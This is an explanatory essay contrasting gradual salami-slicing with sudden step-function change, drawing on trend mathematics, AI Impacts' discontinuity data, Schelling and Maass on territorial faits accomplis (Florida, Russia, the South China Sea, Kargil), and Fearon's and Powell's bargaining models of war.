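# Salami-slicing and step-function progress in technology and geopolitics, and how to tell which one a trend follows

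## What gradual and sudden change mean

Gradual change happens in many small steps, and sudden change in one or a few large ones. The boundary of South Ossetia, a region that broke away from Georgia in a war after the Soviet collapse, has moved gradually. Russian forces have been putting up fences, trenches and "border" signs along it since 2009, and according to Amnesty International's *Behind Barbed Wire* (2018), they have taken over land that Georgia used to administer. Rimple (2013), a columnist for *The Moscow Times*, reported that one new fence stood 300 metres deeper into Georgian territory. The power of bombs, by contrast, changed suddenly. In *Statement by the President Announcing the Use of the A-Bomb at Hiroshima*, President Truman (1945) said one atomic bomb had more than two thousand times the blast power of the largest bomb previously used in war.

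Strategists call the Georgian pattern salami tactics, meaning repeated small gains at a rival's expense, each too small to provoke serious retaliation. Each gain is called a slice. The bomb's pattern is often called step-function progress, after a type of graph in mathematics. People use both terms loosely and call some things "sudden" that fit neither, so it helps to start with the basic shapes a series of numbers can take.

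### Trends, curves and steps

A trend is the path a quantity follows over time, ignoring small fluctuations. Linear growth adds the same amount each period, as in 10, 11, 12, 13. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line. A trend is steady if it continues at its past rate, whether that rate is a fixed amount (linear) or a fixed percentage (exponential) per period. A savings account at 5% interest is on a steady trend, even though it earns more each year.

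An S-curve starts slowly, steepens, and then flattens out as it nears a ceiling. The share of homes with a refrigerator has to follow some curve of this kind, since it cannot pass 100%. The usual formula is the logistic function,

$$y(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where *L* is the ceiling, *m* the midpoint in time and *k* the steepness. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*k*. If *k* is 0.44 per year, that is ten years; if *k* is 44, it is about five weeks. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, which is awkward for forecasters, because the data from those years contain next to no information about where the ceiling lies.

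A step function is constant except for a finite number of abrupt changes in value. Few real quantities stay constant between steps, so the more useful idea is a step on top of a moving trend. A jump is a one-time shift in level, after which the trend continues at its old rate. A bend is a lasting change in the rate, with no immediate shift in level. A break is the date of a jump or a bend.

### Four things people call "sudden"

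Suppose a quantity is 10, 11, 12 and 13 in four successive years, then 15 in the fifth. Continuing the trend would have given 14.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Jump of one extra unit | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Bend (the rate doubles) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

Nobody can tell the jump from the bend in year 5, because the number is 15 in both rows. It could also be a wobble, in which case the number would be 15 again in year 6. The rows first differ in year 6. A larger jump, say to 20, would make the rows differ in year 5, but the reading would still be ambiguous, because 20 fits both a one-off gain of six units and a new rate of seven units a year.

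Jumps in different technologies are usually compared in years ahead of trend, meaning how many more years the old trend would have taken to reach the new level. The jump in the table is one year ahead, since the old trend would have reached 15 in year 6. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases meant to inform expectations about AI, uses this measure throughout. In its worked example, a quantity that has been growing by two units a year was last measured at 600 units and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive.

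How to treat an ambiguous first point is partly a matter of policy. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a cautious one. After a single surprising point, the researchers keep the old rate as their best guess for the future, and they start a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. If readings come once a year, this policy leaves a real change in rate unrecognised for at least a year after it first appears.

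Medical researchers meet the jump-or-bend problem whenever a hospital changes its rules and they want to know what happened next. *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals* separates an immediate effect, which is a sudden change in the level of the line, from a sustained effect, which is a lasting change in its slope. *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* puts both into one equation:

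$$E(Y_t)=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2 X_t+\beta_3 (t-t^*)X_t$$

Here *t\** is the date of the break, and *X* is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. β₀ and β₁ describe the old trend, β₂ is the jump and β₃ is the change in slope. For the table, β₀ is 9 and β₁ is 1. The jump row has its break in year 5, with β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 0. The bend row has its break in year 4, with β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 1. An analyst who instead dates that bend to year 5, the first year off the old trend, gets β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 1 from the same data, and will report a jump as well as a bend. Real series can also contain both a jump and a bend. Superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. In AI Impacts' data on them, a compound from 1987 took the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

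Fast exponential growth is a third thing people call sudden, although it involves no break. A quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, with about half of the increase in the final year. Someone who watches the absolute numbers sees little change for eight years and then a steep rise. Someone who draws a straight line through 4 and 8 will expect 12, get 16, and may record a jump, then repeat the mistake in the following years, even though the growth rate is constant. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* recounts that this confusion was common enough in debates about AI that people switched from "fast or slow" to "continuous or discontinuous". The essay quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI capable of producing 50% GDP growth to arrive before AI capable of producing 100%, probably by some years. It adds that the length of the gap is not essential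 to the definition. Continuous progress requires intermediate stages, but they may pass quickly.

The last meaning depends more on the observer than on the change itself, since people can notice a slow change late. Someone who looked at a map of South Ossetia in 2009 and again in late 2018 would have found fences running through 29 villages along its boundary, by the count the Georgian authorities gave Amnesty International, and might well have called that sudden. This was also partly true of the atomic bomb. Jennifer Keene, in her introduction to the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), notes that the bomb came from a four-year secret project and that most of the country learned of it from that release. The public was surprised both because the power of bombs had jumped and because it had known nothing about the four years of work.

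### A row of slices is a staircase

Salami-slicing is a step function with many small steps. Each fence in Georgia goes up on a particular day, so a detailed enough graph of the territory the country has lost over time looks like a staircase. Salami-slicing differs from a sudden change such as the atomic bomb in the size of its largest step relative to the total change. For readings that all move in one direction, this is the largest single rise divided by the whole rise from first reading to last. The ratio is one tenth for ten equal slices and one for a single jump on an otherwise flat line.

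Fencing in South Ossetia scores low on this ratio, on the available figures. According to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts, Russian personnel fenced over 80 kilometres in a decade. European Union monitors recorded 1,858 metres of new fencing between September 2025 and February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Consolidated report on the conflict in Georgia* (2026). That is equal to a little over 2% of the decade's total. These figures measure lengths of fence, however, not areas of land, and much of the fencing follows the old Soviet administrative line, so it doesn't shift the boundary.

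AI Impacts' method of counting jumps leads to the same conclusion. Because it subtracts the years that actually passed, a quantity that stays flat for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once does not count as a jump. A regular staircase, in which each rise only makes up for the flat stretch before it, therefore contains no jumps by this method, and over a longer period it is a steady trend.

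How large a step must be to count as a jump is a matter of convention. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls a 2007 rise in the ratings of chess programs, worth a bit over five years of progress, a discontinuity. The group's wider investigation counts only rises worth more than ten years, so it lists none for chess between 1984 and 2018. The ratio of the largest step to the total change also depends on the scale. For the quantity that doubled ten times, it is just over one half on an ordinary scale and exactly one tenth on a logarithmic one.

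It depends, too, on how often somebody takes a reading. Imagine a quantity that stands at 100 for centuries, climbs by 10 a year for ten years, and then stays at 200. Yearly readings show ten equal steps, and the ratio is one tenth. Readings once a century over a millennium will probably show a single step from 100 to 200, with a ratio of one. Was the change gradual or sudden? Historians of the book face something close to this. AI Impacts' figures for book production in Western Europe between 600 and 1800 come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, and two of the jumps in them follow the invention of the printing press. At that spacing, a change that took ten years and a change that took one night can leave the same mark on the graph. (Each figure also totals the previous hundred years of production, which blurs the timing further.)

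Some jumps are gradual changes that somebody measured too coarsely, but others would appear however often we took readings. More frequent readings would break up the imaginary decade into ten small steps. But a daily record of the most powerful bomb yet used in war would still show one enormous rise in August 1945, because nobody had used a bomb of intermediate power. When finer readings do not exist, we cannot tell from the data whether a jump was really gradual.

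In practice, the relevant time scale is usually how long the people affected need to respond. A change that takes ten years is gradual for a parliament that can pass a law in two, but abrupt for a forester whose trees take eighty years to grow. People also measure a change against different totals. Michigan Public (2017) reported that farmers along the South Ossetian line had gone to bed thinking their fields were in Georgia and woken to find fences and trenches indicating otherwise. *Diplomats in Georgia visit border area*, from the news site DFWatch, described how Davit Vanishvili, an elderly villager, spoke to visiting diplomats from behind the wire after border guards moved the line 300 metres. His house was a very small part of Georgia's territory, but for him it was the whole change, and it happened at once.

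### How much warning each pattern gives

People can extrapolate a steady trend. Anyone with the first four numbers in the table can predict 16 for year 7, and anyone who knows that a quantity doubles yearly can say roughly when it will be a thousand times larger. The forecast fails if the trend turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, or if a break interrupts it. How badly it fails after a break depends on the kind of break. After the jump in the table, the old forecast is one unit too low every year, and a single correction fixes it. After the bend, it is too low by one, then two, then three, so a forecaster who mistakes the bend for a jump and corrects only once will be wrong again a year later.

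A jump gives little warning in earlier data. Nobody could have predicted the power of the atomic bomb from a graph of earlier bombs. The people who did foresee it knew about the project. Any warning therefore tends to come from knowledge of causes, which secrecy can limit to very few people. Those people may gain a great deal from it. AI Impacts says one possible consequence of a jump in AI is that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower its rivals.

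Gradual change gives plenty of warning, but the warning is easy to ignore because each step is small and somebody can usually dispute it. EU monitors measure the new fencing in Georgia to the metre, yet individual moves are still contested. In July 2017, *Russia quietly moves border hundreds of yards into occupied Georgia* (Pasha-Robinson, 2017) relayed local reports that Russian troops had moved a border sign the week before, and Georgia's president called on other countries to condemn the move. OC Media, a news outlet that covers the region, then confirmed that signs had gone up near the village of Bershueti, but on a different date and without Georgia losing control of any more territory. The position of the old line is also open to dispute. Georgian officials told Amnesty International that Russia combines two Soviet military maps, from 1984 and 1987, which differ over roughly a tenth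 of the boundary. A foreign government would therefore have to decide which map to accept before objecting to a particular fence.

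## Salami tactics: gaining ground in small steps

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary, where the Communist Party won 17% of the vote in November 1945 and controlled the government by 1948. The party's leader, Mátyás Rákosi, later explained to a party training course the method that the Communists had called "Salami Tactics" (*How we took over Hungary*, 1952). They picked out particular members of the largest party, the Smallholders, as reactionaries and demanded their expulsion, rather than attacking the whole party, which had won 56% of the vote. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, then arrests over an alleged conspiracy, and eventually the Smallholder prime minister resigned while on holiday in Switzerland.

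Rákosi described his economic demands in much the same way, though he didn't use the phrase for them. The Communists gauged the likely reaction and began with modest claims. They asked for government control of the banks before they asked for nationalisation of the largest ones, and they took over industry in four or five phases. Time's *Hungary Salami Tactics*, in April 1952, combined the two accounts and attributed to Rákosi the words "thin slice after thin slice", which are missing from the English translation of his address. The salami joke was older than the address. Popik's *Salami Tactics*, an online entry on the history of the phrase, reproduces a June 1947 magazine report that people in Budapest were already saying Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami.

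Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, applied the idea to relations between states. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, wades about, and goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. At no point does he clearly go from obeying to disobeying.

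Governments have this problem because nobody can spell out a commitment in full detail. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so some trespass goes unpunished, and neither side knows exactly how much. An intruder can test the limit by calling the incident a mistake if he meets resistance and carrying on if he doesn't. Each trespass that goes unopposed becomes a precedent that makes the next one harder to object to. In Schelling's words, he can "begin his intrusion on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarge it by degrees. The method needs a continuous range of actions between the trivial and the serious, because a sharp line between them would force him to cross it openly.

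### What counts as salami tactics

For decades most people used the term without defining it. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) gave it a stricter meaning, in which each slice is a fait accompli. This is a change made without the rival's consent, which the rival must then accept or try to reverse. The definition has four features: rivalry, the fait accompli, limited scope and possible repetition.

The two sides in salami tactics must be long-term rivals that count each other's gains as their own losses. This excludes isolated cases of expansion, which Maass says include Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh and China's recovery of Hong Kong.

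The fait accompli requirement excludes threats and accidents. A state that gains a province by demanding it has used coercion, because its rival chose to hand the province over. When a river shifts its bed and moves a border, the change is an accident because nobody decided to make it. Rákosi's own method fits this requirement badly, because the Smallholders expelled their deputies themselves under pressure from a crowd, which is closer to coercion.

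Limited scope means the loss is too small to be worth reversing. An attempt at total victory is therefore not a slice, even if it begins stealthily. A fait accompli can be large and sudden. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, gives the example of Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which took the whole canal at once.

Requiring repetition excludes a single land grab by a state that wants nothing more, but Maass requires only the prospect of repetition. He treats salami tactics as a policy, so a state may have been using them even if its first slice failed. He also includes opportunists, who have large ambitions but no schedule and take a piece whenever they see a chance. So nobody can identify salami tactics from the shape of a graph. A series of territorial losses could come from several unrelated disputes, and a single loss could be the first slice of a campaign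 that someone stopped.

### Why a rival lets a slice go

Maass models the decision as a short game. One state decides whether to take something, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. The rival does better to accept if

$$r > v(i + x_R)$$

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the probability that retaliation reverses the gain, *i* the value of the slice, and *x*<sub>R</sub> the further losses the rival expects if it gives way.

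Slicing works because each loss is too small to justify retaliation. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to the rival, and retaliating has an even chance of success but causes the rival losses of 30. If the aggressor tries to take everything at once, retaliating saves 50 on average, so the rival fights. If the aggressor takes a tenth and the rival expects it to stop there, retaliating saves 5 on average but loses 30, so the rival doesn't fight. The rival can make the same calculation ten times and lose the whole territory.

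The weak point for the aggressor is *x*<sub>R</sub>. A rival that foresees all ten slices should fight over the first one, because the total at stake is again 100. With these numbers it should fight if it expects to lose more than five further slices. Understanding the plan late is of less use. By the sixth slice only 50 is left to defend, and an even chance of saving that is not worth 30, even to a rival that now sees exactly what is happening. (This assumes that retaliation cannot recover the earlier slices.)

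The aggressor has its own calculation. If it expects the rival to accept, it gains whenever the slice plus the further gains it expects, *x*<sub>S</sub>, are worth more than the cost of the operation, *c*. Maass combines the two calculations into

$$r > v(c + x_R - x_S)$$

and reads five conditions off it. Salami tactics appeal most when retaliation is costly (high *r*), reversal is unlikely (low *v*), the fait accompli is cheap (low *c*), the rival has little fear of further losses (low *x*<sub>R</sub>), and the aggressor expects further gains (high *x*<sub>S</sub>).

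The combined inequality no longer includes *i*, the size of the slice. It follows from the two calculations but doesn't guarantee them, so a state can meet all five conditions and still take so much that it provokes the retaliation it hoped to avoid. The limit on size has to come from the definition.

### Florida, 1810 to 1819

The United States took Florida from Spain in pieces. President Madison annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810 and the one around Mobile in 1813. General Andrew Jackson seized most of the remaining Spanish forts in 1818, and Spain ceded the territory by treaty in 1819. Maass finds all five conditions in this case.

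Retaliation would have been ruinous for Spain. Rebels were winning across its American empire, and at a conference in October 1818 the European powers agreed to refuse it military aid. John Quincy Adams, the American secretary of state, made the danger explicit by threatening to recognise the new Latin American republics. A rival with much to lose elsewhere will tolerate a lot, so an aggressor has a reason to keep reminding it of what it could lose.

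Each step made reversal less likely, because the Americans were dissolving Spanish authority as well as occupying land. By the time Jackson finished, Spain held only one fort, at St Augustine. Adams told the Spanish negotiator that if they did not settle soon, Spain would have no Florida left to give. When a rival cannot restore the old situation, it has little reason to risk a war, because retaliating would only punish the other side.

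The American moves into Florida also took little money and few men. Madison sent one agent to West Florida to encourage a rebellion, and local rebels took Baton Rouge for him. In East Florida another agent, George Mathews, started with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Even Jackson's campaign needed little more than a thousand men, and the garrisons at St Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight. Sympathetic locals save an aggressor money and let it deny responsibility.

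Madison and his successor, James Monroe, used that denial to calm Spanish fears. When Britain protested about Mathews, Madison disowned him but told the governor of Georgia not to make the rebels return the land. Monroe rebuked Jackson convincingly enough that the Spanish negotiator believed the general had acted on his own. The Americans also promised a firm border with Spanish Mexico, which Spain wanted more than anything else it could still hope to get. Such reassurance lowers the rival's estimate of what it will lose next and gives an argument to officials who would rather not fight.

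The Americans expected further gains. In the treaty of 1819 the United States renounced any claim to Texas, but six years later Adams, by then president, had his envoy in Mexico ask about moving the border into Texas.

### Georgia, Ukraine and the invasion of 2022

Maass's modern case is Russia, which detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war in 2008, then annexed Crimea and started a separatist war in eastern Ukraine in 2014. He treats the United States as the rival, so the size of a slice depends on how much it matters to Washington. Losing control of about a fifth of its territory was a large loss for Georgia, but for the United States it was a peripheral one that did not justify confronting a nuclear power. President Bush flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did nothing more.

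Russia used several of Madison's methods. It handed out passports in the breakaway regions and then said it was protecting its citizens. In Crimea its soldiers wore unmarked uniforms, and President Putin called them local self-defence groups until the operation was over.

Crimea differed from Georgia in one respect: Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. The model allows for this. A state that is sure of punishment, *u*, should still act if

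$$(1-v)(i + x_S) > c + u$$

so a low chance of reversal can make up for a heavy penalty. Russia's prime minister later put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion. Maass thinks Putin expected less, since oil still sold for around $100 a barrel when he acted, and that he valued the naval base at Sevastopol and the damage to Ukraine's prospects of joining NATO.

Maass says he chose Florida and Russia because they fit his model well. The two cases show how the conditions work but not how often they lead to slicing, because he includes no case in which a state had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

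His article came out three months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days before the invasion, Putin had recognised the two separatist republics in the east as independent and ordered troops into them. If he had stopped there, it would have been another slice much like the earlier ones, confined to land that Ukraine had already largely lost. Instead, Russian forces attacked from several directions and advanced on Kyiv.

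Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is better described as a departure from salami tactics, though it pursued some of the same aims. A slice is limited in scope by definition, whereas Russia sought a decisive victory by trying to take the capital and replace the government. The invasion could still be called a slice on the grounds that Putin may have hoped for a collapse as quick as Crimea's, and that Russia avoided the kind of retaliation it most feared, since no NATO country sent its army to fight, though many sent weapons. Russia's later advances, often a few villages at a time, weren't slices either, because Ukraine was by then resisting every one of them with its whole army.

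### The South China Sea

China has stayed below the threshold more consistently. Maass describes how it has expanded its control around the Spratly Islands through patrols and construction, without conquest or negotiation. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims, after a standoff without gunfire. Between late 2013 and 2015 China built about 13 square kilometres of artificial land on reefs in the Spratlys, and it later added runways and missiles. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the legal basis for most of China's claims, but China ignored the ruling.

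Most of the new land appeared within about two years, so a graph of its area looks more like a jump than a series of small steps. The construction still counts as salami tactics because each act only has to be small relative to the rival's threshold for responding. Dredging sand onto a reef that China already held gave no other country an obvious reason to use force, but reversing the construction would have meant attacking a Chinese base.

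The Philippines has since tried to clarify the threshold. In May 2024 President Marcos said that the wilful killing of a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. The following month Chinese coastguards carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb, which fell just short of that threshold. Maass warns that accidental escalation may be more likely at sea, where states show their control by patrolling and few physical obstacles keep them apart. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coastguard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal. A month later China announced a nature reserve there, one of the mildest ways to assert sovereignty.

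### How common are small seizures?

Dan Altman, a political scientist, separates land that a state simply took, by fait accompli, from land that its owner gave up under threat. In a 2017 article, he counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, against 13 successful coerced transfers. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reported the figure of 112.

The ratio includes only successful gains, so we can't use it to judge which method works more often without also knowing how many threats and attempted grabs failed. The figure of 112 also counts each seizure separately, whether or not the state that made it wanted more, so we can't treat it as the number of slices.

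The data do support Schelling's point about vagueness. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in what he calls geographical grey areas, such as stretches of ambiguous border or islands between two countries. A state can advance in these places without clearly attacking anyone.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. These are attempts, so the number isn't comparable with the 112 gains. According to the summary in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have persisted. Before 1945, states that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area, whereas now they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war.

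### Kargil: a slice that failed

Salami tactics don't always avoid war. In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the season. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which gave Pakistan some reason to think that India would not risk a large war over a few ridges.

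Most of Maass's conditions seemed to hold. The operation took few resources and was deniable, and the posts were very hard to attack from below. But they overlooked the highway that supplied Indian forces further north, so India had far more at stake than the area of land suggested. India retaliated with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but made this less dangerous by keeping them on its own side of the line. In July 1999, with Indian troops retaking the heights and the United States pressing for withdrawal, Pakistan's prime minister agreed to pull back. Hundreds of soldiers had died on each side.

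Maass writes that salami tactics can fail when the aggressor misjudges how much the adversary values the target. Schelling described a similar failure in Cuba, where the Soviet Union kept adding to its military presence, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. An aggressor can't see that limit any better than the defender can, and may discover it only by crossing it.

### Plan or hindsight?

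Hindsight makes it easy to read salami tactics into a series of events. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from his history *Dark Continent*, raises this doubt about the communist takeovers in eastern Europe that gave the term its name. Some observers at the time thought the takeovers followed a three-stage plan: a genuine coalition, a bogus one, and then one-party rule. Mazower suspects that they saw more order than there was. He argues that the Soviet Union was hesitant and uncertain until at least 1947, and that the Hungarian election of 1945 was a humiliation for the communists.

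Rákosi's address doesn't settle whether he had planned the steps in advance. He gave it after he had won, to people he was training, and had good reason to present improvisation as strategy. The joke about the last of the salami shows that people in Budapest saw the pattern before he described it, but by June 1947 little of the opposition was left.

A series of small land grabs may not be a coordinated campaign. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of the seizures since 1945. It argues that states more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, often because of military officers' career incentives. If so, three grabs on one border might be the work of three ambitious officers, and a defender who treats them as a campaign will overestimate what comes next.

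Maass's definition avoids part of this objection because it requires broader ambitions but not a plan. Those ambitions need their own evidence, preferably from before the later slices. Such evidence exists for Florida, since Madison instructed both of his agents to begin in West Florida and then move on to East Florida. The public record for Crimea is much thinner, and Maass himself thinks the fall of Ukraine's president in February 2014 surprised Putin.

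## When small steps keep the peace and when a jump in power brings war

A defender that foresees a whole campaign of slices doesn't always have reason to fight over the first one. The American political scientist Fearon (1996) showed this in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, using a model in which one state can take over another slice by slice without a war, even though both know exactly what is coming. The five conditions in *Salami Tactics* describe a single decision to take something. Fearon's model follows the two states through every later period and includes the fact that taking land makes a state stronger in the next one.

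### The model

Two states, a challenger and a defender, share a territory, and *x* is the challenger's share, from 0 to 1. In each period the challenger announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. Fearon suggests thinking of the announcement as a military grab, which makes it a fait accompli. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory for good, and each side bears a one-off cost, *c*₁ for the challenger and *c*₂ for the defender.

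The challenger's chance of winning, *p*(*x*), depends on the share it held in the previous period, because it hasn't yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. A defender that fights at once therefore faces the old odds. If it waits, it enjoys its remaining land for another period but then faces worse odds.

Let the whole territory be worth 1 per period. To the states, a benefit next period is worth δ times the same benefit now, where the discount factor δ measures how much they care about the future. With δ = 0.9, owning the whole territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1−δ) = 10.

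The defender accepts a new division if fighting now is worth no more to it than keeping its remaining land for one period and then being free to fight in the next. For a defender that is neutral about risk, the condition is

$$\frac{1-p(x_{t-1})}{1-\delta}-c_2\;\le\;(1-x_t)+\delta\left(\frac{1-p(x_t)}{1-\delta}-c_2\right)$$

The left side is the value of fighting now. On the right, the first term is this period's land and the large bracket is the value of fighting next period. The bracket also gives the value of next period if the defender accepts instead of fighting, because the challenger will always take just enough to make the two equally good for the defender. The challenger prefers this to war because it keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

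### Twenty-five slices and no war

Take the simplest case, *p*(*x*) = *x*, in which a state with 60% of the land wins 60% of the time. The condition then simplifies to

$$\frac{x_t-x_{t-1}}{1-\delta}\le c_2(1-\delta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_t-x_{t-1}\le c_2(1-\delta)^2$$

In the first version, the left side is the value to the defender of keeping the slice forever. The right side is what the defender saves by delaying the cost of a war by one period. The defender gives way as long as the slice is worth less than the delay.

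Fearon uses formulas, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose *c*₂ = 2 and δ = 0.9. Each slice is then 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. A defender with half the territory gets 5 − 2 = 3 from fighting. If it gives up a slice, it gets 0.48 this period plus 0.9 × (4.8 − 2), which is also 3. The two options remain equal in every later period, so the challenger takes another 0.02 each time, and after 25 slices the defender has nothing left. The defender foresaw this from the start, but it never had anything to gain by fighting.

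(The end could come sooner than the formula allows. A defender with a fifth of the territory left expects 0.2 × 10 − 2, or nothing, from a war, so after 15 slices it has no reason to refuse a demand for the rest.)

A more damaging war makes the slices thicker, while more patience makes them thinner. The link between land and power also makes them thinner. If land had no effect on the odds, the challenger in this example would take 0.2 in the first period and then stop. With the link, the defender knows that each concession weakens it and bargains harder over every one, so the challenger needs ten periods to reach 0.2, but it keeps taking land after that.

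The example depends on the assumption that the challenger makes all the offers. When each state's odds of winning a war exactly match its share of the territory, neither would ever rather fight than live with the existing border, so the rules of bargaining determine which state absorbs the other. Fearon acknowledges that different rules could produce almost any path in this case.

### A river in the way

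Slicing stays peaceful because a thin slice of land brings only a thin slice of power. Rivers and mountain ranges can break that link. Suppose that the challenger's odds equal its share up to a river, and that any foothold on the far bank raises them by an extra amount *J*. If the foothold itself is too small to be worth anything, the same condition becomes

$$J\le\frac{c_2(1-\delta)^2}{\delta}$$

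With the numbers above, the limit is 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2 percentage points. This figure is calculated from Fearon's condition and isn't one he gives. The defender refuses any slice that raises the challenger's odds by more than that, however little land is involved. If the river adds ten points to the challenger's odds and lies at the halfway line, fighting is still worth 3 to the defender, but letting the challenger across is worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × (4 − 2), or 2.3.

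Refusal doesn't have to mean war, since the challenger may decide to leave the border where it is. It attacks only if it is what Fearon calls dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division for ever. For a risk-neutral challenger this requires

$$p(x)>x+c_1(1-\delta)$$

When the odds match the shares this can never hold. The status quo freezes at the river, and the salami tactics end there.

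War breaks out only when a challenger's strength has outgrown its territory. Suppose the challenger holds half the land but would win 72% of the time, with war again reducing each side's payoff by 2. Fighting is worth 5.2 to it, slightly more than the 5 it gets from the existing border. If a foothold across the river would raise its odds to 78%, the defender gets 0.8 from fighting now and 0.68 from letting the challenger cross, so the defender refuses and the challenger attacks.

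Both sides do badly out of this. If the challenger could take another 5% of the territory and commit to stopping there, it would have 5.5 and the defender 4.5. But it can't commit to that, because once it crosses the river it will be strong enough to demand more, and the defender knows this. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example of a small area that confers a large military advantage. The ridges above Kargil also fit this description.

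Fearon's result also bears on whether imbalances of power cause wars. Diplomats have said for centuries that they do, while scholars such as A.F.K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey replied that weak states give way to strong ones. That reply works when a concession leaves the balance of power alone, but not when the concession itself would shift it sharply. Even then, Fearon expects war only when the imbalance is moderate, because a very strong state already owns most of what it could win and a very weak one has no hope of winning.

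### Where the slicing stops

Where there is no river, the slope *b* of *p*(*x*) near an even split determines the outcome. If *b* is above 1, a small gain in land improves a state's odds by more than the size of the gain, which Fearon calls offence dominance. If *b* is below 1, the odds improve by less than the gain in land, and defence is dominant.

If *b* = ½, then *p*(*x*) = ¼ + *x*/2. With the earlier numbers and an even split to start, the first slice is about 0.036 and each later one is about 9% smaller than the one before, so the challenger's share approaches 90% of the territory. At that point the defender has 10% of the land but a 30% chance of winning a war, so fighting is worth 3 − 2 = 1, the same as its land. This split is far from a balance of power because war is so costly. If war cost the defender 0.2 instead of 2, the slicing would stop at 54%.

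When *b* = 2, the first slice is only about 0.011, but each one is about 5% larger than the last, because every concession weakens the defender more than it satisfies the challenger, and the defender is eventually eliminated. But a challenger that starts with less than 30% of the land is too weak to demand anything and has to appease the "defender" with concessions until it has almost no land left.

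So in the model, whether the slices are growing or shrinking is a better guide to where a campaign is heading than how big they are. These endings are also more robust than the 25 equal slices. Fearon proves that the broad pattern holds under any bargaining rules that let both states fight in every period, provided each state is dissatisfied with some divisions of the land and land keeps moving in one direction.

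### Preventive war

Power can shift without any land changing hands when one country's economy grows faster or its engineers build a new weapon. The declining state may then start a preventive war, one fought now to avoid a worse position later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that this is the same problem as the war at the river.

A rising state that wants peace has to buy time from a rival that is, for the moment, stronger. It can hand over everything today. It can't promise much of tomorrow, because by then it will be able to take more by force and will have no reason to keep its word. War follows if

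$$M_2(t)>1+\delta\,[B-M_1(t+1)]$$

Here *M*₂(*t*) is what the declining state can secure by fighting now, *B* is the value of holding the whole territory forever, and *M*₁(*t*+1) is what the rising state can secure by fighting in the next period. The right side is the best peaceful offer the declining state can believe. Powell rearranges the condition to show that war comes when the shift in power within one period is larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting.

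Powell usually measures the cost of war as the share *d* of the territory's value that the fighting destroys. Suppose *d* is 0.2, δ is again 0.9, and the rising state's odds of winning will go from 30% to 60% next period and stay there. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the declining state. The best credible offer gives it the whole territory for one period and 0.52 of it in each later period. That is worth 5.68, slightly more than fighting, so peace holds. If the odds were going to 80% instead, the best offer would be worth 4.24, and the declining state would attack. It attacks when the rise is more than about 31 points, and this threshold falls towards 25 as the states become more patient.

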